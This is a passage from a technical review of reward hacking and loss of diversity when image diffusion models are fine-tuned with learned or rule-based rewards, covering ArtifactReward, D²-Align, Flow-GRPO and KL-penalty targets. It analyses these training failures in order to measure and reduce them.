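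To find out why no reward discouraged these faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one image as clean and the other as faulty. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, about what chance would give. The aesthetics predictor did so in only 84. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, since it can still recognise a warped object such as a racket. ImageReward was the most accurate existing reward, at 68 per cent when ties count as half correct.

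Combining HPS with the detector made training steadier and improved more of the measurements, but the colours stayed oversaturated and the faults remained. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) had more success with an ensemble of scorers in a different task, filling in missing parts of pictures. Combining rewards can cancel biases that differ between them, but it cannot supply a signal that they all lack.

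### Adding a reward for clean images

Hong and colleagues' remedy is ArtifactReward, which uses a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters to answer whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The model's weights stay fixed, and a program improves the wording of the question instead. It collects labelled images that the current wording gets wrong, uses a language model to propose revisions, and keeps the versions that best separate clean from faulty images. About 200 labelled images are enough. ArtifactReward reached 80 per cent on the 202 pairs, although it had the advantage of being tuned for this kind of judgement.

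They then added it to each of the training rewards. GPT-4o rated the resulting images on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. These are the results for the larger Janus-Pro, with 7 billion parameters:

| Training reward | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
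| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS + detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS + detector + ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training on HPS alone made the images prettier but less realistic than the starting model's, and slightly less faithful to the prompt. If GPT-4o's ratings are a fair guide to what people want, this is reward hacking. In the smaller Janus-Pro, with 1 billion parameters, HPS training instead raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452, perhaps because the starting images were so poor that almost any training towards good-looking images helped.

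ArtifactReward improved realism in every setting on WISE, usually with some loss of aesthetic quality. The benefit was less consistent on a second benchmark, where adding it to HPS and the detector left the larger model's total score practically unchanged, at 1.0152 compared with 1.0156 without it. ArtifactReward is also a learned scalar reward, so a policy trained on it for long enough may develop faults that it does not detect. Like any reward that scores one image at a time, it does nothing to preserve variety, and Hong and colleagues did not measure variety.

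### Preference mode collapse

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this convergence in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. They call it "preference mode collapse" when training on a preference score narrows a model to a few high-scoring kinds of output, such as one glossy style or constant overexposure. They regard it as a form of reward hacking that research on image quality had overlooked.

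Their benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts in four groups of 800. Each prompt names an attribute explicitly, so a model that ignores the attribute gives itself away. Each group has its own measure:

- **Identity.** The prompts ask for portraits of people who differ in age, ethnicity, gender and features. A face recognition network turns each face into a vector, and the score is the mean cosine similarity between faces. Lower is better.
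- **Style.** The prompts name one of 27 art styles. A program finds the real painting closest in style to each generated image, and estimates what share of a large collection of paintings the model would reach with unlimited images. It divides this by the same estimate for real paintings.
- **Layout.** The prompts ask for two to five objects of one kind, such as three boats. A detector locates the objects, and the score is 1 minus the average overlap between the layouts of different images for the same prompt.
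- **Tone.** The prompts ask for particular levels of saturation, brightness and contrast. The score is the sum of the standard deviations of these three quantities across the images.

Only the layout score compares images made for the same prompt, while the other three mainly detect collapse across prompts. None of the four measures whether the variety was requested. A model that chose brightness at random would score well on tone, and one that drew four boats instead of three would raise its layout score, because the extra boat doesn't overlap with anything.

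Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1 with four methods. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO are policy gradient methods, while SRPO and their own method, D²-Align, use the gradient of the reward. They also tried DanceGRPO with D²-Align's correction to the reward.

| Model | HPS-v2.1 | GenEval | Identity (lower is better) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
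| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.623 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO + correction | 0.319 | 0.641 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

Flow-GRPO achieved the highest HPS score and lost the most variety on every measure, including three quarters of FLUX's style coverage. It generated nearly identical faces for different descriptions and failed to produce dark or black-and-white pictures when prompted for them. Adding CLIP to the reward restored much of its style coverage, to 0.133, but DanceGRPO's coverage fell further, from 0.130 to 0.108.

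When 20 human evaluators chose the model that best produced the requested range of tones, they picked plain FLUX 26.7 per cent of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3 per cent and Flow-GRPO 7.7 per cent.

### How D²-Align corrects the score

D²-Align starts from an observation about prompts. HPS-v2.1 gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered picture that was supposed to be minimalist. When Chen and colleagues appended "realistic" to the prompt they gave the scorer, the picture's score fell to a level closer to human judgement. Finding the right word for every bias would be slow, so they look for a direction in the scorer's text-embedding space that does the same job. The method has two stages:

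1. Freeze the generator and the scorer, and create a learnable vector b_v with as many dimensions as the text embedding e_text.
2. For each prompt, compute e_+ and e_−, which are e_text + b_v and e_text − b_v rescaled to unit length. Combine them into a new text embedding, ẽ = e_− + ω(e_+ − e_−), with ω = 1.5.
3. Score the frozen generator's images against ẽ instead of e_text, and adjust b_v to raise that score. This takes 3,000 steps.
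4. Freeze b_v, unfreeze the generator, and train the generator to raise the corrected score. This takes 20 steps.

In both stages, the program adds known noise to a finished image, runs one denoising step and uses that noise to reconstruct a clean image for the scorer. The gradient then passes through only that step instead of the whole denoising path.

The resulting model was as varied as FLUX in tone and more varied on the other three measures, and its HPS score was 0.343, up from FLUX's 0.310. It also scored higher than FLUX on ImageReward, PickScore and the aesthetics predictor, but lower on GenEval. The PickScore result is slightly weaker evidence because Chen and colleagues also used PickScore to choose ω. In a blind comparison of all five models on 100 ordinary prompts, evaluators chose D²-Align's image as the best overall 48.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected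 by chance.

### What the correction can and cannot do

If b_v is short compared with e_text, the rescaling in step 2 matters little and ẽ comes to about e_text + 2b_v. Up to a constant factor, the corrected score is then roughly

e_img · e_text + 2 e_img · b_v,

where e_img is the image embedding. The first term is the original HPS score. The second depends on the image but not on the prompt, so it has the same form as a linear aesthetics predictor. This is the right form for the problem, since a bonus for glossy pictures that applies to every prompt can be offset by a penalty that applies to every prompt. With the bonus gone, a minimalist prompt and a baroque one can have different best images again.

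Chen and colleagues describe the corrected score as more faithful to human preference, but it is unclear whether training b_v achieves this, because the training uses no human judgements or measure of diversity. It only raises the score of images that the frozen generator already produces. Under the approximation above, the easiest way to do that is to point b_v towards the average embedding of those images. The second term would then reward images for resembling the pretrained model's usual output, and the method would work partly by keeping the trained model close to the pretrained one. This would explain why the correction restores variety that the pretrained model had, but not why D²-Align exceeds FLUX on style and layout.

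Differences in training length also complicate the comparison. D²-Align and SRPO trained the generator for 20 steps, and DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO for 300. Steps are not equivalent across the two kinds of method, but both short runs ended with lower HPS scores and more variety. The fairest test is DanceGRPO with and without the correction, because nothing else changed. The correction improved all four diversity scores and brought GenEval from 0.522 back to 0.641, but it also reduced the gain in HPS over FLUX from 0.051 to 0.009. Some of that lost gain presumably came from gloss that people would not have valued. But, as with HRF-D, ordinary DanceGRPO might have kept nearly as much variety if training had stopped at the same HPS score.

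The correction does not remove the incentive to collapse within a single prompt, because training still maximises one number per image. For "a shop sign that says OPEN, in black and white", the original score might favour a saturated neon sign and the corrected score a proper black-and-white one. A policy that fully maximised the corrected score would draw that same black-and-white sign every time. The layout scores show no sign of this yet: D²-Align scores 0.636 and the corrected DanceGRPO 0.604, against 0.563 for FLUX. But layout is only one aspect of an image, and these runs stopped well short of the maximum.

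## Text-reading and object-counting rewards: correct answers in worse images

Rewarding a model for correct text or object counts can make its images worse, even though these rewards seem harder to exploit than a learned preference score. They check narrower questions with definite answers, while a preference score can be wrong about which image people would prefer. *Flow-GRPO*, which brought GRPO to flow matching, used text-reading and object-counting rewards to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Text accuracy rose from 0.59 to as much as 0.93 and the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, but training without a KL penalty also reduced image quality.

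### What the two checks measure

The text reward compares the letters that an OCR program reads in the image with the quoted words in the prompt. GPT-4o wrote 20,000 training prompts for this task. Some describe a whole scene, such as an example in *GDRO* (2026) that includes dusk, a city skyline and a hero's silhouette, but the reward depends only on the quoted words.

GenEval checks more, but only about objects. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, built it around Mask2Former, a network that finds and outlines objects of 80 everyday kinds. The program then applies a test that depends on the prompt:

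- **Presence.** The detector must find each requested object with a confidence of at least 0.3.
- **Number.** The count must match the prompt. The threshold here is 0.9, because the detector tends to report surplus objects when an image contains several of a kind.
- **Position.** The program compares the centres of the two objects, which must be a minimum distance apart.
- **Colour.** The program crops the image to the object, paints the background grey, and has CLIP choose among 11 colours.

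The original score is pass or fail. For training, Liu and colleagues add partial credit, so an image with the correct count but the wrong colour or position still gets some reward.

GenEval's colour test removes the background before measuring colour, and its other tests use only the outlines and labels of objects. Lighting, texture and anatomy affect the score only if they stop the detector from recognising an object. Ghosh and colleagues note that GenEval can verify how many people are in a picture but not how many fingers they have.

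### One round of Flow-GRPO

Each round of training has four steps.

1. The model makes 24 images for a prompt, using 10 noisy denoising steps for each. With t running from 1 (noise) to 0 (image), one step is

   x_{t+Δt} = x_t + [ v + (σ_t²/2t)(x_t + (1 − t)v) ] Δt + σ_t √|Δt| ε,

   where v is the model's velocity and ε is fresh Gaussian noise. The bracket is the drift of the stochastic sampler, rewritten so that it needs only the velocity. The noise level is σ_t = 0.7 √(t/(1 − t)), which is 2.1 at t = 0.9 and 0.23 at t = 0.1. The images in a group therefore receive their largest random changes early, while the composition is forming.

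2. The check scores the finished images, and the program converts the scores to group-relative advantages. Suppose 18 of 24 signs read "OPEN" and six have one wrong letter. The rewards are 1 and 0.75, and the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73. A legible sign gets +0.58 whether the street behind it is sharp or smeared.

3. For each denoising step, the program takes the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one and maximises

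   min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_c, 1 + ε_c) A ),

   where A is the advantage and ε_c is the clipping range. For a good image, the gain stops growing once ρ exceeds 1 + ε_c. For a bad one, it stops once ρ falls below 1 − ε_c.

4. If the run uses a KL penalty, the program subtracts β times a term proportional to the squared difference between the policy's velocity and the reference model's.

With β = 0, the reward is the only signal of which images are better. The clip limits how far the policy moves in one round, but the ratio in each round is relative to the latest policy, so small changes can accumulate over hundreds of rounds.

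### What training without a penalty did

Liu and colleagues checked the results on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts for testing image generators. Without a penalty, training on GenEval lowered DeQA, which measures distortion and damaged texture, from 4.07 to 2.77, and ImageReward from 0.87 to 0.44. Training on text lowered DeQA to 3.66 and ImageReward to 0.58.

With β = 0.04, the policy's task scores were almost the same, at 0.95 on GenEval and 0.92 on text. In the same order, DeQA stayed close to its starting value, at 4.01 and 4.06, and ImageReward rose to 1.03 and 0.95. The paper's claim of "very little reward hacking" is based on these penalised runs, which needed longer training. Even with the penalty, Liu and colleagues saw occasional hacking on certain prompts.

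They describe the damage from the two rule-based rewards mainly as a loss of quality. They reserve their strongest description of lost diversity for PickScore, where different starting noises led to nearly identical images. But they judged diversity by eye. He and colleagues measured it, and found that it also falls under rule-based rewards. These are their results for the same model, trained with β = 0 and the usual division by the standard deviation:

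| Score | Before training | 600 steps on text | 2,000 steps on GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy (OCR) | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 8.11 | 6.73 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 21.82 | 21.92 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.07 | 4.67 | 4.80 |
| CLIPScore | 28.2 | 27.9 | 28.4 |
| Diversity | 21.84 | 18.15 | 15.6 |

The diversity figures appear to be multiplied by 100. Diversity fell by 17 per cent in the text run and 29 per cent in the GenEval run, but the GenEval run was more than three times as long, so the table does not show that counting is the more harmful reward. Training on the text reward also made the model worse at drawing the right objects, which that reward does not measure.

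The other preference scores fall along with HPSv3. A fall in HPSv3 alone would be weak evidence of lower quality, because that model scores attractive pictures higher even when the prompt asks for something plain. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports a human evaluation in which training on the text reward likewise improved text alignment but made the images less attractive.

The diversity figures need more caution. DINO features reflect what is in a picture, and pictures with blurred or empty backgrounds have less content that can vary. Some of the measured drop in diversity may therefore be the same loss of quality counted twice. A drop in average distance could also mean either that whole kinds of image have disappeared or that all the images have become somewhat more alike.

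He and colleagues found the same pattern with DiffusionNFT, a different algorithm that adjusts the velocity directly and needs no step probabilities. After 400 training steps on GenEval without a penalty, the GenEval score was 0.94, but HPSv3 had fallen to 5.66 and diversity to 11.78.

This result suggests that GRPO's clipping is not the only cause. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) attributes the rapid decline in quality to faulty clipping. As *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* explains the argument, the probability ratios drift below 1 on average during training, so the fixed clipping range around 1 no longer works as intended, and the ratio for a good image has further to rise before it reaches the upper limit. Recentring the ratios gave *GRPO-Guard* better held-out scores at similar rewards, so faulty clipping probably does speed up the damage. But images from DiffusionNFT also deteriorated,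 and that method has no such ratio to clip.

### What the images look like

When He and colleagues prompted the model trained on the text-reading reward for a storefront with a name on it, the images were noisy, with blurred backgrounds and artefacts. Images from the GenEval-trained model had similar faults, as well as Gibbs artefacts (ripples beside sharp edges).

*GDRO* describes a more gradual change under the text reward. Flow-GRPO makes the lettering larger and bolder and turns it to face the viewer, while other parts of the scene shrink or vanish. In some other examples, most of the picture has become a flat drawing on a plain background, with objects out of proportion. *GDRO* distinguishes this loss of detail from failures in which image quality breaks down directly. *GRPO-Guard* follows training on the text reward further. The lettering takes up more and more of the image until correct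 text is all that remains, and the richness and diversity of the scene collapse.

These faults probably have more than one cause. Larger lettering is easier for the OCR program to read, so it raises the reward directly. Grain in the sky may not help the program, but it may be a side effect of training, because each update changes weights that affect the whole image and the reward does not penalise changes that leave the text legible.

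The short sampling procedure may also favour large letters. Liu and colleagues show that images made in 10 noisy steps have shifted colours and blurred fine detail, whereas images made in 40 look the same as those from the ordinary sampler. They found that using 10 steps made training over four times faster without lowering the final reward. But small lettering that would be legible after 40 steps may blur after 10 and lose reward, while large lettering stays legible. Comparing the size of the lettering after training with 10 steps and with 40 would test this explanation.

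### Incomplete and inaccurate rewards

A reward can be inaccurate, meaning it gives the wrong answer about what it is supposed to measure, or incomplete, meaning it leaves out something people care about. A policy could hack even an OCR reward that never misread a letter, because the reward would still be incomplete.

Suppose the true reward is A + B, where A is text accuracy and B is the quality of everything else, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The reference model has A = 0.6 and B = 0.8, for a total of 1.4. A policy that renders every sign perfectly but smears the rest of the street might have A = 1 and B = 0.3, for a total of 1.3. This policy maximises the proxy A but has a lower true reward than the reference model, so A is hackable under the formal definition of reward hacking. A policy with A = 1 and B = 0.9 would receive the same proxy reward, so B depends on the path training takes.

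Visible faults can appear because a reward is inaccurate or because it is accurate but doesn't measure overall image quality. Hong and colleagues found that training led to images with artefacts across a range of reward models. A preference score that favours such an image over a clean one is inaccurate, because it is supposed to capture what people prefer overall. But an object detector that reports a racket in the image can be correct even when the racket is warped.

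Inaccurate and incomplete rewards need different tests. An inaccurate reward shows up when an independent measure of the same attribute fails to improve. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) uses this kind of test when it argues that its GenEval gains are not reward hacking because CLIPScore, which measures agreement with the prompt, also rose. That is reasonable evidence that the objects are in the images. It is little evidence against hacking through incompleteness, since CLIPScore also rose slightly in He and colleagues' unpenalised GenEval run, while HPSv3 fell by almost a third. *Reward Score Matching* itself reports a modest late decline in PickScore, which it attributes to GenEval not measuring aesthetics.

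Other results suggest that much of the improvement on these tasks is real. When He and colleagues trained an unpenalised model on prompts for one to nine objects, its accuracy on prompts for ten rose from 0.01 to 0.28. Liu and colleagues' penalised model nearly doubled its score for placing objects correctly on T2I-CompBench++, a separate benchmark with different objects and relations.

GenEval is also somewhat inaccurate. It agreed with human annotators on 83 per cent of images, while the annotators agreed with each other on 88 per cent. Its detector may merge overlapping objects of the same kind, and is less reliable on clip art than on photographs. When a policy scores 0.95 on GenEval, some of the gain may come from drawing objects in the way the detector handles best.

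A better detector would correct those errors but would still ignore the background. To fill such gaps, He and colleagues used a reward weighted 80 per cent on text accuracy, 10 per cent on an aesthetic score and 10 per cent on ImageReward. The policy then took much longer to learn to render text. The added scores are also learned from human judgements, so they introduce the inaccuracies of model-based rewards.

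### Why variety falls when many images would pass

Many kinds of picture can earn the reward, since a correct sign can hang on any street and four giraffes can stand in any landscape. If every kind passed equally often, the reward would not favour any of them, although chance could still eliminate some. In practice, some kinds pass more reliably. *Reward Score Matching* notes that GenEval favours simple, unambiguous images that its detector recognises easily. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, four giraffes standing apart are more likely to pass than four that partly hide one another, even though a person would count both correctly.

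Suppose half of a policy's images for a prompt show a large sign facing the viewer, and 98 per cent of these pass. The other half show a small sign in a busy street, and 70 per cent pass. If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, its mean is 0.84 and its standard deviation is 0.37. The average advantage is +0.38 for a large sign and −0.38 for a small one. Training therefore moves probability towards large signs, although most of the small ones were correct.

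Training still discourages small signs as they become rare. When they make up only 5 per cent of the images, the standard deviation is down to 0.18 and the average small sign has an advantage of −1.47. The policy could also learn to write the text on small signs better, and some of its improvement presumably comes from this. But that would be a new skill, whereas it can already draw large signs and only has to do so more often.

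The update does not restore the kinds of images that this process removes. Li and colleagues point out that the group-relative advantage depends on an image's reward and not on how probable the image is under the policy, so dropping a kind of image carries no direct penalty. If all 24 images in a group pass, every advantage is zero and the reward gives no training signal for that prompt, whether the images show 24 different streets or the same street 24 times.

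For this reason, the spread of rewards within a group is a poor measure of variety on these tasks. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) reports that reward variance falls steadily during ordinary Flow-GRPO training and interprets this as a drive towards mode collapse. That interpretation may be right for a learned score, which gives different images different values. But with a pass-or-fail check, the variance also falls to zero when the model gets every image right.

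The loss of diversity also extends beyond the training tasks. He et al. measured diversity on DrawBench, whose prompts cover 11 categories, rather than on the training prompts. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a tendency to draw plain scenes, learned from training on signs and object counts, can carry over to prompts that were never scored for either.

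## What a KL penalty asks the model to become

With a KL penalty of β = 0.04, Liu and colleagues' model did almost as well on text and object counts as it did without one, and its images stayed close to their original quality. The penalty changes the optimal policy from one that may draw only the highest-scoring image to a specific distribution over many images, which has an exact formula.

### Deriving the target

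For a single prompt, let π(x) be the probability that the policy draws image x, and π_ref(x) the probability that the reference model draws it. The penalised objective is

J_β(π) = E_π[ r(x) ] − β KL(π, π_ref).

Writing out the KL divergence and taking out a factor of −β gives

J_β(π) = −β E_π[ log π(x) − log π_ref(x) − r(x)/β ].

The last two terms in the bracket combine into −log( π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) ). The products π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) do not add up to 1, so they need dividing by their total, Z. The result is the tilted distribution,

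G(x) = π_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Substituting it into the objective gives

J_β(π) = −β KL(π, G) + β log Z.

Because Z does not depend on the policy, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to G. If the policy can represent any distribution, the optimal policy is G.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that KL-penalised training is a distribution-matching problem and that researchers should judge it by its target distribution. This complicates the argument in *TMPO* that such training inherits the risk of collapse because it still optimises a scalar reward. Since the training also matches a distribution, the risk depends on what that distribution looks like.

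### How β sets the odds between two images

Dividing G(x) by G(y) removes Z:

G(x)/G(y) = ( π_ref(x)/π_ref(y) ) × exp( (r(x) − r(y))/β ).

The odds between two images are their odds under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in reward. Three pairs of images show the effect of β:

| β | Equally likely in the reference, one scores 0.1 more (better : worse) | 9:1 in the reference, equal scores (common : rare) | 9:1 in the reference, the rare one scores 0.1 more (common : rare) |
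|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 : 1 | 9 : 1 | 8.1 : 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 : 1 | 9 : 1 | 3.3 : 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 : 1 | 9 : 1 | 1 : 2,400 |

β affects the odds between the two images only when their scores differ. If the rare image scores higher, β determines which of the two is more probable under the target.

A KL penalty also makes negligible differences in reward harmless. In the earlier example, image B scored 6.1001 and image C scored 6.1003. If the reference model gives both images equal probability and β = 0.01, C is only 1.02 times as likely as B under the target distribution.

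β is measured in the same units as the reward, so the same value can be weak for one reward and strong for another. At β = 0.04, an image that passes a pass-or-fail check is about 70 billion times as likely under the target as one that fails, if the reference model draws both equally often. A lead of 0.05 on HPS-v2.1, which is about what DanceGRPO gained in Chen and colleagues' experiments, multiplies the odds by only 3.5.

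GRPO also changes the effect of β, because it divides the reward differences by the group's standard deviation. This shifts the balance between reward and penalty just as multiplying β by the standard deviation would with the raw reward. In the earlier example of large and small signs, the standard deviation fell from 0.37 to 0.18 as small signs became rare. That alone would halve the effective β, so the target becomes sharper as the policy loses variety.

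### The case that the target is too narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues use the ratio formula to argue that lost variety is often what the objective specifies, in which case better optimisation would not prevent it. They call a target multimodal only if every high-reward output has a high probability. Two common settings fail this test:

- **A small β with varied rewards.** At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a lead of 0.1 makes one output about 10⁴³ times as likely as another that the reference model draws equally often.
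- **Equal rewards with unequal reference probabilities.** A correct but rare output stays rare relative to a correct and common one, and lowering β does not help.

Two outputs are equally likely under the target when the rarer one has a reward lead of

r(rare) − r(common) = β log( π_ref(common)/π_ref(rare) ).

For a 9:1 reference, the required lead is β ln 9, or 0.22 at β = 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this condition in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. The two high-reward modes scored 0.75 and 1.0, and the better one was less likely under the reference model. By the formula, the two should be equally likely at β = 0.132. The trained policy did switch from the common mode to the better one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

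### Penalising the forward KL instead

The forward KL punishes a missed mode without limit, so an obvious remedy is to replace the penalty with β KL(π_ref, π). GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum then becomes

G_fwd(x) = β π_ref(x) / (Λ − r(x)),

provided that the reference model can draw an image with the highest reward. Λ is a number above that reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. This target can also concentrate on one mode when β is small, and it also leaves equally rewarded images at their reference odds. They conclude that coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the relative sizes of the rewards and reference probabilities, rather than on the direction of the KL.

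At small values of β, however, the direction makes a large difference. These are the odds for two images that the reference model draws equally often, when one scores 0.1 more than the other:

| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 : 1 | 2.4 : 1 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 : 1 | 20 : 1 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³ : 1 | 200 : 1 |

The forward-KL penalty preserves far more variety here, but it can be much worse at preventing reward hacking. Suppose the reference model draws one garbled image once in a billion samples, and the reward function scores that image 0.1 above all the others, which are tied. At β = 0.01, the target distribution under a reverse-KL penalty produces the garbled image about 0.002 per cent of the time, while the target under a forward-KL penalty produces it 90 per cent of the time. The forward KL averages over what the reference model draws, so it barely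 penalizes a model for drawing something that the reference model almost never draws.

A forward-KL penalty also doesn't turn training into forward-KL minimisation. When a policy minimises the forward KL to a fixed target h, the incentive to draw image x more often is proportional to h(x)/π(x). When it maximises reward with a forward-KL penalty, the incentive is r(x) + β π_ref(x)/π(x). The reward term is not divided by π(x), so no fixed target h reproduces this incentive unless the reward is constant. As the policy loses a rewarded mode, the incentive to recover it therefore grows only through the penalty term, which is scaled by the probability the reference model gives that mode.

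Minimising the forward KL to the tilted distribution G would mean training the model in the ordinary way on samples from G, but drawing those samples is generally intractable. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that keeping a model's high-scoring outputs and retraining on them can be seen as an approximation of this training.

### MARA: changing the reward to equalise the modes

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), builds the equalising condition into the reward. The program chooses a threshold τ for a good output. In each batch, it finds the output z that the reference model considers most likely among those scoring at least τ. It leaves rewards below τ alone and replaces each reward above it with

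r̄(x) = r(z) + β( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(x) ).

Putting r̄ into the formula for the tilted distribution cancels π_ref(x), so every output above the threshold has the same probability. In the 9:1 example with equal scores and β = 0.1, MARA adds 0.22 to the rare output's reward, which makes the target ratio 1:1.

In the simplest test, a language model had to pick 1 or 2 at random and earned a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs across a range of β values collapsed to a single answer. With MARA, many runs produced the two answers about equally often.

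This result supports MARA, but it does not fit the explanation that the objective specifies the collapse. Both answers earned the same reward, so the odds between them were the same in the target distribution as in the base model. Most collapsed runs ended on 1, which the base model already favoured. Any run that ended on 2 had moved away from the objective's optimum.

The identity J_β(π) = −β KL(π, G) + β log Z may explain why the penalty did not prevent this. If a policy keeps only a share s of the target G's probability mass, its objective falls by β log(1/s). Dropping half lowers it by 0.69β, which is 0.0007 at β = 0.001, while a valid answer earns a reward of 1. Random differences between batches could easily outweigh such a small loss.

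The other tests had more mixed results. In open-ended chat, adding MARA to the RLOO training algorithm raised the score on a reward model not used in training from 1.28 to 1.45 with a reverse-KL penalty and to 1.60 with a forward-KL penalty. The average number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.88 to 4.14 and 4.62, respectively. But a measure of diversity in meaning stayed below the untrained model's 0.220, at 0.186 and 0.193. On two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4 to 12 per cent more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method, although some of these gains were small compared with the variation between runs. It did not consistently increase the structural variety of those molecules.

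GX-Chen and colleagues did not test MARA on image diffusion. One obstacle would be that MARA needs the reference probability of a finished output, which is easy to calculate for a language model but intractable for a diffusion model.

The larger problem is that MARA equalises the probability of individual images instead of kinds of image. Most possible pictures containing a legible "OPEN" are covered in grain, because there are so many ways to add grain without making the letters unreadable. The ordinary tilted distribution contains few of these pictures because the reference model rarely draws them. MARA removes the reference model's influence above the reward threshold, so its exact target for a text-reading reward would consist mainly of grainy signs. Stopping training early might hide this, and a more complete reward would reduce it, but MARA makes the result depend much more on the reward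 being right.

### What the tilted distribution preserves

The same formula also supports a defence of the KL penalty. If rewards are finite and β is above zero, the target gives some probability to every image that the reference model can generate. This guarantee has limited practical value, since an image with a probability of one in 70 billion will almost certainly not appear in a set of ten. But the penalty does remove the unpenalised objective's incentive to eliminate images completely.

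Under GX-Chen and colleagues' definition, a target also fails to be multimodal if it preserves an existing imbalance. If the reference model draws nine daylight signs for each night sign and both kinds score the same, the target keeps the 9:1 ratio. It therefore fails the definition, although it has not collapsed.

For a pass-or-fail reward, the target is quite varied even when β is tiny. As β approaches zero, the target becomes the reference distribution with the failing images removed. If the reference model draws large and small signs equally often, and 98 per cent of the large signs and 70 per cent of the small ones pass, as before, the target contains 58 per cent large signs and 42 per cent small ones. Without a penalty, any mixture of passing signs is equally good, including one with no small signs. A small β only weakly discourages dropping the small signs, because doing so lowers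 the penalized objective by only 0.54β.

Tilting can even increase variety. Suppose the reference model produces two modes in a 9:1 ratio. If the rarer mode's reward is higher by exactly β ln 9, the target distribution gives both modes equal probability.

### A theorem about lost diversity

This example contradicts a theorem in *MIRO* (Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues, 2026), which proposes giving an image generation model reward scores as inputs during pretraining, so that it needs no separate reward training. To support this approach, *MIRO* states that the tilted distribution always has lower entropy (is less spread out) than the reference distribution unless the reward is constant, and that the expected distance between two samples also falls. The paper calls the penalised objective "DDPO", although the version of DDPO that Black and colleagues tested had no KL penalty.

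Suppose a reference model draws images from two narrow clusters with the same shape and spread, such as daylight signs and night signs, at a ratio of 9:1. The reward is constant within each cluster but β ln 9 higher for night signs. Tilting by this reward makes the ratio 1:1. The entropy from the choice of cluster rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats, and the rest of the entropy stays the same. The chance that two samples come from different clusters rises from 18 to 50 per cent, so the expected distance between samples also rises. The reward is not constant, so both claims are false as stated.

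The claim about entropy does hold if the reference distribution is uniform, since no other distribution over the same images is more spread out. More generally, a slight tilt changes the entropy by approximately

−(1/β) × Cov( r(x), log π_ref(x) ),

where the covariance is over images from the reference model. A slight tilt therefore lowers entropy when the reward favours images that are already common, and raises it when the reward favours rare ones. Reward training often has the second aim, since developers use it to obtain things that the pretrained model seldom gets right, such as ten objects in one picture.

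However, the increase in entropy disappears when β is very small. In the two-cluster example, the mix is more even than the reference only when the reward gap is below 2β ln 9. With a gap of 0.1, β must be above 0.023. Dufour and colleagues also state that the target concentrates on images close to the maximum reward as β approaches zero, and this part of the theorem is correct. The target can still have considerable variety if many different images reach that maximum.

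Dufour and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Kwa and colleagues about reward hacking. If a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward under a KL penalty without becoming any more useful. The ratio formula helps explain why. A garbled image with a reference probability of one in a billion needs a reward lead of 20.7β to become as likely as an ordinary one. At β = 0.1 that lead is 2.07, which is impossible when rewards run from 0 to 1 but possible when a learned score has no fixed upper limit.

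### Why fixed starting noise changes the target

The derivation so far penalises the distribution of finished images. Diffusion training usually penalises the denoising path instead, because the probability of each step is known, unlike that of a finished image. The KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's paths from the same starting noise is a weighted sum, over the steps, of the squared differences between their velocities. Training changes how the model denoises but not the distribution of the starting noise.

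Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, show that this penalty generally does not lead to the tilted distribution. If x_T is the starting noise and x_0 the finished image, the optimum is

p*(x_T, x_0) = π_ref(x_T, x_0) exp(r(x_0)/β) / Z(x_T).

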